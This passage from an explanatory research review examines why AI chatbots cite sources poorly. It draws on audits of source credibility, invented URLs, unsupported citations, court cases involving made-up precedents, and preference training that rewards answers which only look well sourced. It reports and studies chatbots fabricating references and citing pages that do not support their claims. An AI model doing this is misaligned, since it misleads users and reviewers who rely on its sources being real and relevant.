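The BBC enforces its restrictions and has threatened Perplexity with legal action. In the news test, Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2%, and Claude in none. Suzgun and colleagues suggest that Grok's higher figure may reflect looser crawling rules more than a better search. A chatbot that follows a publisher's restrictions can therefore look worse at finding original sources.

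Claude still answered 90.4% of the questions correctly, because other sites had reported the same facts. Blocking seems to affect who gets the credit more than whether the answer is right, at least for stories that many outlets cover. If only one outlet has reported a local story, the chatbot may have no other source to use. The Tow Center's test showed that blocks don't explain every failure to name the original source.

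### How good the chosen sources are

Audits of source quality have produced better results than this view might suggest. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) asked chat assistants about 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, on health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local matters. They asked about each claim in six ways, three as a fact-checker and three as someone who believed it, and then looked up the cited websites in a database of media ratings.

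| Chatbot | Credible sources | Non-credible sources | Chats citing a disinformation site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 15% |

The last column is higher because each chat contains many citations. GPT-5 averaged 20 per chat and Perplexity 6, so GPT-5 had more chances to include one that wasn't credible. GPT-4o did worst on the war in Ukraine, where 4.55% of its sources weren't credible. Across the four chatbots, the researchers found about 130 citations of disinformation sources about the war, roughly three-quarters of them tied to Russian propaganda outlets.

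GPT-4o's share of non-credible sources rose from 1.8% to 2.7% when the user asked as a believer, but the margins of error overlap. Of GPT-5's sources, 85.8% were credible when it used its slower "thinking" mode, compared with 69.8% otherwise. GPT-5 switched to this mode automatically in only 58 of 600 chats, so differences in the questions may explain some of the gap.

These percentages exclude unrated websites. The claims were also fairly easy to research because fact-checkers had already written about them, and fact-checking sites supplied 27% of GPT-4o's citations. Claims that nobody has fact-checked could lead to worse sources.

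Agnoli and colleagues compared the pages cited in Google's AI Overviews with the top five ordinary results for the same health questions. The overviews cited only 44.4% of those results. Cleveland Clinic, a US academic hospital, supplied 8.0% of the ordinary results but 4.7% of the overviews' citations. The UK's National Health Service supplied 3.1% of the ordinary results and 1.5% of the citations, while WebMD, a commercial health publisher, supplied 1.4% and 2.0%.

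The overviews' sources scored lower on four of six quality criteria, which covered matters such as authorship, dates and disclosure of funding, but all the differences were small. Some of the gap may come from the number of sources, because overviews with citations averaged 8.5 sources and a longer list probably reaches further down the rankings. The pattern may not hold outside health. Agnoli and colleagues note that Xu and colleagues found the overviews' sources more credible than ordinary results for general searches.

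Source quality was almost unrelated to how well the overviews answered the questions. Accuracy and completeness had a correlation of −0.05 with one set of quality criteria and 0.10 with the other, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Most of the accuracy points the overviews lost were for omissions. Where physicians had named a specific wrong or harmful statement to avoid, 22.2% of the overviews made one.

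This counts against the view, as does the earlier finding that overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that the overviews may rely more on the model's weights than on the retrieved pages. That would fit the news results. This morning's news isn't in a model's training data, so whether it answers correctly depends largely on the search. But the training data may cover caffeine in pregnancy well, and the model could then write the same answer whatever the search returns.

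### What better search should repair

If the view is right, better retrieval should repair most bad sourcing. The news test gives a rough upper limit for accuracy. The six chatbots averaged 88.1%, and 71.5% of their errors fell into the two retrieval types. Removing all of those errors would give:

*88.1% + 71.5% × 11.9% = 96.6%*

There is no similar estimate for citations, because the study didn't check whether the cited pages supported the answers.

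The proposed remedies address different steps of the search. Suzgun and colleagues recommend indexing more Hindi pages, ranking local-language sources higher and handling different spellings of Hindi names better. Agnoli and colleagues want Google's overviews to give priority to academic and government sites. Licences could restore access to pages that publishers now block. When a search finds nothing suitable, the user should be told, and the model should not fill the gap from its training. AWS describes its own tool as working this way.

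Strauss and colleagues propose that every provider publish a standard record of the pages each search retrieved, their relevance scores and the pages the answer cited. This wouldn't directly improve answers, but it would show whether a page missing from the citations never reached the model or reached it but went uncredited.

Searching doesn't always improve accuracy. When Amani and colleagues turned search off for prompts where the models had chosen to use it, factual accuracy fell for GPT-5.3, Grok and DeepSeek but rose slightly for Claude, from 3.29 to 3.41 out of 5. Onweller and colleagues' audit also shows that finding relevant pages isn't enough, because a relevant page may not support the claim it is cited for.

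## The view that chatbots are rewarded for looking well sourced

On this view, training more or less rewards a chatbot for showing sources, whether or not they support its claims. People who rate the chatbot's answers notice citations but seldom open them, so training favours answers that look well sourced. If this is right, better search would do little to solve the problem.

### How ratings become training

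After pretraining, developers usually train a model further on people's preferences. A rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. From many such choices, developers build a reward model, a program that gives any answer a score. The scores have to predict the raters' choices, typically through the Bradley–Terry formula:

*Probability that a rater prefers B to A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of A − score of B))*

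The chatbot then practises on new questions, and training makes the kinds of answer that score highly more likely. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) points out that the people who collect these choices often don't specify what raters should look for. The reward model therefore learns to favour whatever features the chosen answers tend to have, including features that only look like quality.

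Suppose two answers tell the pregnant woman how much coffee she can drink. Answer A has three citations, and someone has verified that each one supports its claim. Answer B has eight citations that nobody has checked, and five of them support nothing. One rater in ten opens the links:

| Raters | Share of raters | Prefer A | Prefer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the links | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Don't open the links | 90% | 40% | 60% |
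| All raters | 100% | 45% | 55% |

B wins, so the reward model scores it about 0.2 higher than A. With these figures, A would win only if more than a fifth of raters opened the links. Training then makes answers like B more common. In the next round, raters may be comparing answers with eight citations each, and they prefer one that adds a ninth or tenth. Adding a link is easier than checking that it supports the claim, so the number of citations can grow while their quality stays the same or falls.

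### Votes for irrelevant citations

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that people vote this way. The researchers ran a public website where users asked any question, saw answers from two anonymous chatbots, and voted for the one they preferred. Between 18 March and 8 May 2025, they collected about 24,000 conversations and 12,652 votes from users in 136 countries.

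The researchers used a Bradley–Terry model to estimate how an answer's features correlated with winning. The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual in such models, an answer with one standard deviation more citations than an equally good rival would win about 55% of the time.

For about 800 conversations, a language model also judged whether each cited page supported its claim. The coefficient for the number of supporting citations was 0.29, almost the same as the 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Citations that contradicted their claims had no significant effect. Many of the irrelevant citations were near misses that a voter would have had to read the page to notice, such as a page on a related subject or a claim that went slightly beyond its source.

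These are correlations, as the researchers acknowledge. Longer answers also did better, with a coefficient of 0.334, and they have room for more claims and more citations of both kinds. Some of the apparent preference for irrelevant citations may therefore be a preference for detail. The votes are also noisy. When three experts judged 100 of the comparisons, they agreed with the users 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

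Voters may like extra citations, but another result shows that other qualities can easily outweigh them. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, cited fewer sources than similar models without this step. Yet the three best performers were all reasoning models, with an average win rate above 60%. Miroyan and colleagues found that these models filtered out irrelevant pages.

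### An experiment with random citations

An experiment can separate the effect of citations from the effect of answer quality. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 303 people recruited online in March 2024. Each person asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers cut the answers to three sentences and randomly assigned each person to see zero, one or five citations.

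The citations appeared as numerals, and a web address popped up when someone moved the mouse over one. For some participants the addresses came from a Google search for the text of the answer. For others the researchers swapped in addresses from earlier participants' questions, so an answer about the moon might cite a page about tax.

| Citations shown | Average trust, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 7.73 |
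| One | 8.10 |
| Five | 8.17 |

People trusted answers with citations more, but five citations earned no more trust than one. This doesn't fit the idea that people reward every extra link, although someone who sees two answers side by side may pay more attention to the number of citations.

Ding and colleagues also report that even random citations raised trust, but their figures support this only weakly. In their statistical model, including citations raised trust by 0.39 points and making them random lowered it by 0.27, so random citations scored only 0.13 points higher than none. With about 870 ratings in one group and 1,064 in the other, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

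The penalty for random citations is puzzling. Anyone who didn't use the mouse to check a citation saw the same numerals in both groups. People checked only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations (9.8%), too few to lower the whole group's average by 0.27. Part of the gap could come from differences between the people in each group, as could part of the 0.39.

People who checked a citation tended to trust the answer less, but checking may not have reduced their trust, since people who already doubt an answer have more reason to check it. The researchers started from the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone involves not monitoring them. Seeing a random address didn't make people trust the next few answers less. Where people had checked random citations, trust averaged 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers with no citations. Random citations therefore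 brought no measurable increase in trust once someone had checked them, though checking meant only glancing at an address.

### Forty-eight missing sources

Raters who are supposed to examine sources can miss problems too. In *Plausibility as Failure* (December 2025), Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues described how three academics evaluated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat. The second of three rounds covered everyday problems, such as the April 2025 power cut in Portugal and Spain. The evaluation form included questions about whether the references were real, credible and on topic.

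DeepSeek's answer about the power cut lacked 48 of its sources, but this hardly affected its marks, which averaged close to the maximum of 5. None of the evaluators mentioned the 48, though one noticed that some references were missing and added that the two available ones were credible. The sources may have been lost when a colleague copied the answers into documents for the evaluators, since a copying mistake had already spoiled the citations in the first round.

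The evaluators tended to find answers with more sources more credible. They gave good marks to a Gemini answer about rising crime that had nine credible references, although more than half had little to do with the question. But they sometimes marked down answers with sound references, and sometimes liked answers with few.

Three people from one university can't show how common this is. But they were researchers who knew they were evaluating chatbots, and they still missed faults they could have found by quickly checking the links. They also reported that the work was overwhelming. Paid raters with long lists of comparisons could have the same difficulty, and an automatic check for missing links would reduce that difficulty somewhat.

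### Why many answers have no source at all

Chatbots often cite nothing, though if visible sources please people, they should cite something in nearly every answer. Supporters of the view can point to a pressure against sourcing, since searching makes the user wait and, as in Huang and colleagues' comparison, gives the model far more text to process.

Users may not reward the expense of searching in ordinary conversation. Miroyan and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without search on a general chat site, hiding the citations so that they couldn't sway the vote. Of 544 comparisons, 245 were ties, 143 went to the version with search and 156 to the version without. Search won more often on factual questions, and a model without search clearly did worse on the site for search questions. A developer who wants satisfied users therefore has a reason to search for some questions and answer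 the rest from the model's weights, so many answers have no page to cite.

It is less clear that developers leave out sources because short answers read better. A link takes up very little space, and voters generally preferred longer answers, though this preference was weaker for simple factual questions, where the coefficient for length fell from 0.334 to 0.156.

Models seem able to tell where sources belong. *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (Ando and Harada, 2026) compared which sentences people and models picked as needing a citation. Where Wikipedia's editors had marked a sentence "Citation needed", every model except a small version of Llama picked it more often than people did. Two exceeded the human rate by more than 25%. Tuning these models to match people's choices might make them cite sources for such sentences less often.

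Developers also decide when a chatbot should search, both through training and through written instructions. OpenAI (2025) publishes general rules for how its models should behave in its Model Spec. In the version of 27 October 2025, it asks for citations "when appropriate" in answers on subjects where people hold different views, and tells the model to search when its knowledge is probably out of date. In one example, a user asks for the population of Paraguay. In the good answer, the model searches the web and names the source of its estimate, while in the bad one it gives an old census figure from memory.

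The rules on uncertainty are firmer. When the model has no good guess, it should say something like "I don't know", and the document treats giving no answer as better than giving a wrong one. One example concerns an unguessable code that a computer calculates from a word. The model should say it isn't sure and recommend a tool. The same advice would suit a half-remembered page number or DOI. Most of the popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined don't distinguish between a wrong answer and no answer.

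But the ranking depends only on whether an answer is right and how confident it sounds, so adding a source to a correct answer doesn't raise its rank. In another example, about a company takeover, the recommended answer begins "There are reports suggesting" and doesn't say whose reports they are, so a model could follow it closely and still give the reader nothing to look up.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. This intention rules out some motives for pleasing users, but a rater who sincerely wants the most helpful answer can still choose one with eight bad links.

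### Rewarding support instead

Developers can tell raters to check citations, and *SciArena* (2025) suggests that this could work. It collected 20,832 votes from 102 researchers on answers to scientific questions. Each researcher had published at least two peer-reviewed papers and had an hour of training. The number of citations barely mattered to their votes (coefficient 0.039). They tended to favor answers with citations that a model judged to be supporting (0.155) and to vote against answers with irrelevant or contradicting ones (−0.154), which *Search Arena*'s voters had rewarded.

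The training may not explain the better result, since the raters were also experts and the questions were different. Both answers in each pair also drew on the same 30 passages from scientific papers, which made wildly wrong citations less likely.

Hou and colleagues reanalysed 12,249 of these votes, along with 169 from a similar dataset. Raters in both datasets could open the sources. They favoured answers that drew on a wider range of sources but had fewer citations overall, probably because they disliked seeing the same papers cited repeatedly. In the smaller dataset, they also penalised answers whose numbered citations didn't match the reference list.

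Annotators in the 2023 audit of search engines needed four minutes to check each answer. At that rate, checking both answers in each of *SciArena*'s comparisons would take about 2,800 hours. A large company could afford that, but developers often save money by using language models as raters, and these can be worse than people at noticing bad sources.

Hou and colleagues tested four such model judges, none of which could open the cited pages, by altering one answer's reference list. Scrambling the words in the titles or changing the years lowered the judges' chance of choosing that answer by 5.9 to 20.1 percentage points. Swapping the web addresses, so that titles led to the wrong pages, lowered it by only 2.0 to 4.0 points, and the effect was significant for just two judges. The judges reacted to how references looked and largely missed the wrong links, which would matter most to a reader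 who clicked. The researchers recommend giving human and model raters explicit criteria for citations and letting the models access the sources.

Developers can also reward a citation only when a person or program has verified that it supports its claim, and researchers have trained models this way. The verifier has to be accurate, because training will favour any bad citation it accepts. Choosing answers by automatic score had a similar effect in Gao and colleagues' experiment.

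### From votes to training

None of these studies trained a chatbot on the preferences it collected. *Search Arena* makes a good case that ordinary users tend to vote for answers with visible citations, almost regardless of whether the citations support the claims. The idea that such votes have made commercial chatbots cite badly is an inference, because a company's raters may work more like *SciArena*'s researchers than like visitors to a public website.

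Some evidence also counts against this view. Gemini cited nothing in most of the answers that Strauss and colleagues examined, which is hard to explain if training strongly rewards looking well sourced. Supporters could attribute this to cost or to Google's design choices. But if they explain many citations by one pressure and a lack of citations by another, their view can fit almost any result unless they say beforehand which pressure should be stronger.

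A fairly simple way to test this view directly would be to train two copies of the same model on the same pairs of answers. The first copy would be trained on votes from raters who saw only the answers, and the second on votes from raters who opened every source. If the view is right, the first copy should cite more pages and have lower citation precision.

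## Does web search stop chatbots from inventing references?

If chatbots invent references only because they learned facts without learning the sources, web search should end the problem. A chatbot that has just retrieved ten pages has their real addresses in its input and only has to copy them. Under the other views, chatbots would still invent some references. If the search system is the main cause, a chatbot should still invent references when the search finds nothing suitable. If training rewards looking well sourced, a chatbot may add references beyond the ones it found.

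Chatbots without search often invent references. *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content* (Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT had made up 47% of its references. Newer models do better, but 17 of the 100 references that GPT-4.1 gave Niimi still matched no paper. Wu and colleagues found in a medical test that models without search gave valid web addresses only 40% to 70% of the time, and concluded that models with search avoid inventing addresses.

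### Telling an invented address from a stale link

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch tested that conclusion more widely in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. Their program requests each cited web address much as a browser would, and counts the link as dead if the server returns an error or doesn't respond. It makes an exception for the error that websites typically use to block automated visitors, since those pages usually exist.

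The program then looks up each dead link in the Wayback Machine. A copy from any date shows that the page once existed, so the link is stale. If the archive has no copy, the researchers count the link as invented.

They examined about 23,000 addresses from ten systems, all with web search, that had answered the same 100 research questions in Chinese and English:

| System | Addresses per question | Dead links | Invented |
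|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.4 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 17.4 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 41.2 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3 | 5.4% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.1 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.4 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 3.0 | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 4.0 | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o | 3.9 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 113.1 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

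By this measure, every system invented some addresses even though it could search. The rates are well below those for models working from memory, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because the studies used different questions and models.

Rao and colleagues report that deep research agents invent web addresses more often than simpler systems that search once and answer, at combined rates of 10.7% and 4.8%. Google's agent, which supplied almost three-quarters of the agents' addresses, accounts for the entire difference. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight simpler systems, including all four from OpenAI. A typical report from Google's agent contained about 15 invented addresses, compared with one or two in a report from OpenAI's agent.

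The researchers suggest that an agent working through many pages may blend parts of real web addresses into plausible new ones. OpenAI's agent might avoid this by citing only pages it has opened. The researchers couldn't confirm either explanation without seeing how the products work, but the contrast suggests that a long report can cite many sources without inventing many of them.

The four simpler OpenAI systems gave about 110 dead links between them, and the archive had no copy of any of those pages. A search engine's index always contains some pages that have since disappeared, so a system that copies addresses from search results should cite a few of them. Rao and colleagues think these models, despite having search, may have written addresses without taking them from the results.

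### Gaps in the archive

The Wayback Machine has never archived some real pages. If one of those goes offline, the test counts it as invented, which raises the measured rate. Counting slow or overloaded websites as dead has the same effect if the archive also lacks the page. The test can also miss an invented address, for instance if the website shows its home page instead of an error. Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, but they are better read as estimates because the errors go in both directions.

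A rough correction is possible. Suppose the archive holds only a certain share of the real pages that have gone offline, called its coverage here. Then:

*Invented share = dead share − (stale share found in the archive ÷ coverage)*

For OpenAI's deep research agent, 10.1% of all links were dead, and the archive had copies for 6.6%. The remaining 3.5% were counted as invented. If the archive had saved only 80% of the real pages that later went dead, the agent's rate of invention would fall to 1.9%, and if it had saved about 65%, the rate would fall to zero. Where the table shows the lowest rates, most of the links counted as invented could therefore be real pages that the archive missed.

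Gaps in the archive are less likely to explain the result for Google's agent. With coverage of 80%, its rate would still be 12.0%, and coverage would have to be as low as 28% for the rate to reach zero. The correction doesn't change the rates for the four OpenAI systems without stale links. The test could have been wrong for other reasons, such as a tracking code at the end of an address that stops the archive from recognising it. Unless that happened often, these systems did invent addresses while they had access to search.

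This rules out the simplest version of the memory view, that chatbots invent references only because they lack real pages. The invented addresses may still come from memory, since a model can generate an address from its weights even when its input contains real ones. But poor memory doesn't explain why it would do that instead of copying a real one. The software may let the model write any address, or the model may have learned in training to add extra references.

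### Dead links in different fields

Rao and colleagues also collected 168,021 web addresses from three newer models' answers to questions written by experts in 32 fields. The share of dead links ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. Claude Sonnet 4.5's share varied most, from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in health care and medicine. In that field, GPT-5.1 had 7.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 5.3%.

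The figures cover all dead links, including stale ones, so they don't prove that chatbots invent more medical sources. The researchers also took the addresses from the search tools' output, not from the text the models wrote. A dead address in a list of search results is more likely to belong to a page that has moved than to be invented. Medical pages move often, as guidelines change and hospitals reorganise their websites.

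### Giving the models a link checker

Rao and colleagues then tested whether models could repair their own links. They built urlhealth, an 83-line program that reports whether a link works, is stale, is probably invented, or can't be classified. Three models answered 435 of the expert questions with access to the tool. Two could use it without limit, while Gemini had a single round of checking after writing its answer.

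| Model | Dead links without the tool | Dead links with it | Unclassified with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

The unclassified addresses include pages behind paywalls and on sites that block automated visitors. The researchers opened a sample of unclassified addresses from the earlier test in a full browser and found that 11% were dead. At that rate, unclassified addresses would add one to two percentage points to the figures with the tool and would also raise the figures without it.

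GPT-5.1 does worse in another of the paper's breakdowns, where 1.8% of its addresses are classed as probably invented and 0.6% as stale, or 2.4% in total. That breakdown counts every address the model proposed, so it may include some that it later dropped.

The comparison may also overstate how much the tool helps. The figures without the tool seem to cover every page the search returned, and GPT-5.1's searches returned about 46 addresses per question across the full set of expert questions. With the tool, the model gave about 11. Some of the drop in dead links could therefore come from choosing fewer pages rather than repairing bad links.

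Even with these reservations, the experiment is encouraging. The models remembered sources no better than before, yet a simple check left very few clearly dead links. However, the tool can't tell whether a page supports the claim, so a model could replace an invented link with a working but useless one.

A weaker model, GPT-5-nano, gained much less. In a preliminary run, 7.5% of the links in its final answers still didn't work, and 48 invented addresses remained after up to 14 rounds of correction. The model called the tool correctly but then kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged. Developers could have the software delete flagged links instead of relying on the model's judgement.

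### The same models with search on and off

All ten systems in the main audit had search, so the audit couldn't show what search changed. *Reference Accuracy in Large Language Model Chatbots* (Pastucha, Skarżyński and colleagues, 2026) came closer by testing two models with and without search. It compared three versions of ChatGPT (4.0, 4.1, and 4.1 with search) and three of Gemini (1.5 Pro, 2.5 Pro, and 2.5 Pro with search).

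The researchers asked each chatbot for papers on guidelines for 25 ear, nose and throat topics, and repeated the requests on three consecutive days. Each topic came from a guideline paper with at least 100 citations. The researchers looked for all 1,947 references in PubMed, Web of Science and Google Scholar, and sorted them by type of error. They counted a reference as accurate if every detail was right, with or without a DOI.

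The two versions with search did best, with ChatGPT-4.1 getting 51% of its references right and Gemini 2.5 Pro getting 41%. Search helped, but about half of the best chatbot's references still had something wrong or missing.

Most of those failures were errors in references to real papers rather than inventions. Sometimes the chatbot gave a DOI with one wrong digit, which led to a different paper. It also sometimes added authors who hadn't written the cited paper. Pastucha and colleagues noticed that these extra names often seemed to come from other works listed on the same page. If they are right, a chatbot can retrieve the correct page and still mix up the details while copying them, which better memory or search wouldn't prevent.

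Wholly false references accounted for between 1% and 22% of ChatGPT's lists and between 0% and 26% of Gemini's. These ranges cover versions both with and without search, so we can't tell from them how much search reduced the invention of references.

If the memory view is right, chatbots working without search should reference frequently cited papers more accurately than others. The study's abstract reports such a pattern, but the relationship was statistically significant only for ChatGPT-4.0, the oldest ChatGPT version. This is weak evidence against the view, because the study covered only 25 topics, all from well-cited papers. Smith and colleagues' test is a better guide because it was much larger and included obscure topics.

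*AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, a report from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre, describes an audit of 250 health answers from February 2025. Researchers asked Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok 50 questions each and requested scientific references. The median score for the completeness of references was 40%, and no chatbot produced a fully accurate list.

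A real reference with missing details also loses marks, so that score doesn't mean that 60% of the references were invented. The researchers also wrote many of the questions to push the chatbots towards bad advice. They describe the chatbots as not looking things up by default, so the audit mainly shows how chatbots handled references before search became more common. The chatbots declined to answer only two of the 250 questions, which fits the argument that models learn to guess when they should say they don't know.

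### Invented references in courts and published reports

Courts have the best records of the harm. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023, two lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the other side and the court questioned the decisions, the lawyers submitted copies that ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

This case is one of many in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris. He generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. Most entries involve fake citations, but some involve other made-up content.

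The database had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) notes that most involve people representing themselves.

New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin told Robert that better models and tools largely explain the decline, and he doesn't consider the total high. More careful lawyers could have produced the same trend, and nobody knows how many filings used AI. The decline is consistent with chatbots inventing fewer references, but it can't show whether search is the reason.

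At least one recent case of an invented reference seems to have involved search. The Guardian, quoted in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), reported in November 2026 that a senior Crown prosecutor had cited an imaginary precedent in the High Court in England. The newspaper understood that the precedent came from an AI answer generated during an internet search. The prosecutor may well have thought she was reading a search result.

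Specialist legal tools that retrieve documents before answering also make errors. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found hallucination rates between 17% and 33% for such tools. Hallucinations can include wrong statements about real cases, so the rate of invented cases was probably lower.

Invented references have also reached published work. Pastucha and colleagues mention a US government report on children's health that seemed to list several references that AI had made up. Hale reported in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full* (June 2026) that a publication about AI by the consultancy KPMG was full of AI hallucinations.

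Invented references also appear in research papers. Rao and colleagues cite a check of 17,842 papers from three language technology conferences, which found invented references in 0.28% of the 2024 papers and 2.59% of the 2025 papers. The share is still small, but it rose about ninefold in a year, even though researchers in this field should know the risk.

### What is known about current models

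None of these audits tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, and their results may not apply to such recent models. Developers' own reports could provide the missing evidence, but a general hallucination score isn't enough. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, shows why. The two are configurations of one model, the version before Fable 5.2.

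To measure factual hallucination, Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 questions on 41 topics with search turned off. The score was the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, and declining to answer counted as zero. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57, slightly below the earlier Mythos 5, because it declined less often and gave more correct answers but also more wrong ones. The test shows how readily the model guesses from memory, but not whether it invents references when it has search results.

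In another, more relevant test by the company, which used simulated conversations, Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to make up or misrepresent the contents of files, tool outputs and users' messages. Search results are a kind of tool output, so this is a hopeful sign. The card also lists DRACO, a test that grades research reports partly on the quality of their citations, but lists no separate test for invented references.

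*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that the latest version, Mythos 5.2, sometimes invoked literature "with only shallow contextual relevance" during exercises with expert teams. The complaint is about the papers' relevance rather than their existence. The strongest models may now misuse sources more often than they invent them, but one remark without a count isn't enough to establish that.

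### A test that would settle the question

A better test would give one current model the same questions, on both familiar and obscure topics, under three conditions: with search off, with search on and supplying enough good pages, and with search on but the useful pages removed from the results. Researchers would run each question several times and use the same wording to ask for sources each time.

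If poor memory is the only cause, the model should invent almost no references in the second condition. If invented references disappear there but return in the third, better search would prevent many of them, although the model would still have to learn to report when it has found nothing. If the model still invents references when its input contains enough good pages, neither memory nor search can fully explain the problem. The researchers could then ask for more sources than the search had found, to see whether pressure to fill a list makes the model invent more.

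The researchers would also need to save every address that appeared in the model's input, including links within the pages it read. Any cited address missing from that record would have come from the model, even if the page existed. The researchers could identify these addresses without relying on an incomplete archive.

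## Is the source lost in searching or in writing?

Researchers disagree about why chatbots cite sources that don't support their claims. Some think the search fails to find the right page. Others think the search finds it, but the model then cites it for claims it doesn't support. For the caffeine question, the search might miss the HSE page, or the model might have the page and wrongly cite it for the claim that two cups of any coffee are safe.

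In the news test by Suzgun and colleagues, retrieval accounted for 71.5% of wrong answers, which is the main evidence for blaming search. An audit of research reports is the main evidence for blaming the writing, because the reports' links nearly always worked and led to pages on the right topic.

### Working links, unsupported claims

In that audit, Onweller and colleagues had 14 models search the web and write cited reports on 130 research questions from two public benchmarks. A program paired each sentence with its citations, and the researchers tested whether each cited page opened, was on topic, and supported the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence.

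| Model | Questions with a cited report | Links that worked | Pages on topic | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 100% | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
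| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 16.7% | 100% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the linked pages were on topic, but the pages supported the claims they were cited for only 39% to 77% of the time. The three open models usually failed to produce a report with citations.

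Each model may have answered only about 30 questions. Every figure in the first column is a multiple of one-thirtieth, and a score out of 130 couldn't be 83.3% or 96.7%. If so, gaps of a few points between models mean little.

The researchers also varied how many tool calls (searches and similar actions) two of the models could make. The table shows the share of claims with support:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
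|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

At every depth, at least 92% of the cited pages were on topic. Onweller and colleagues conclude that the models found good pages but, because of information overload, lost track of what each one contained. If they are right, the models lose the source while writing, not while searching.

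GPT-5.4's fall is too large to be chance, but it was uneven. More than half of it came between 2 and 10 tool calls, and most of the rest between 100 and 150. Claude's decline is less certain because its samples were probably small. At 50 tool calls, for example, its scores for support and relevance match 30 and 48 out of 49 citations, and a sample of that size has a margin of error of about 14 points. More searching may also lead a model to write longer reports with more specific claims, which are harder to support however well it keeps track of its pages.

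### Where the audit may be too strict

When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the audit's program applies it to all the preceding sentences that have no citation. Suppose a chatbot writes four sentences about caffeine and links to the HSE page after the last one. If the page supports that sentence but the other three came from elsewhere, the audit records one supported claim out of four. The rule is reasonable because a reader can't tell how far back the link applies either, but it counts some missing citations as wrong ones.

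The audit also checks each source separately against the sentence that cites it, so if two sources each support half of a sentence, both could fail. Liu and colleagues' audit of search engines would have accepted both.

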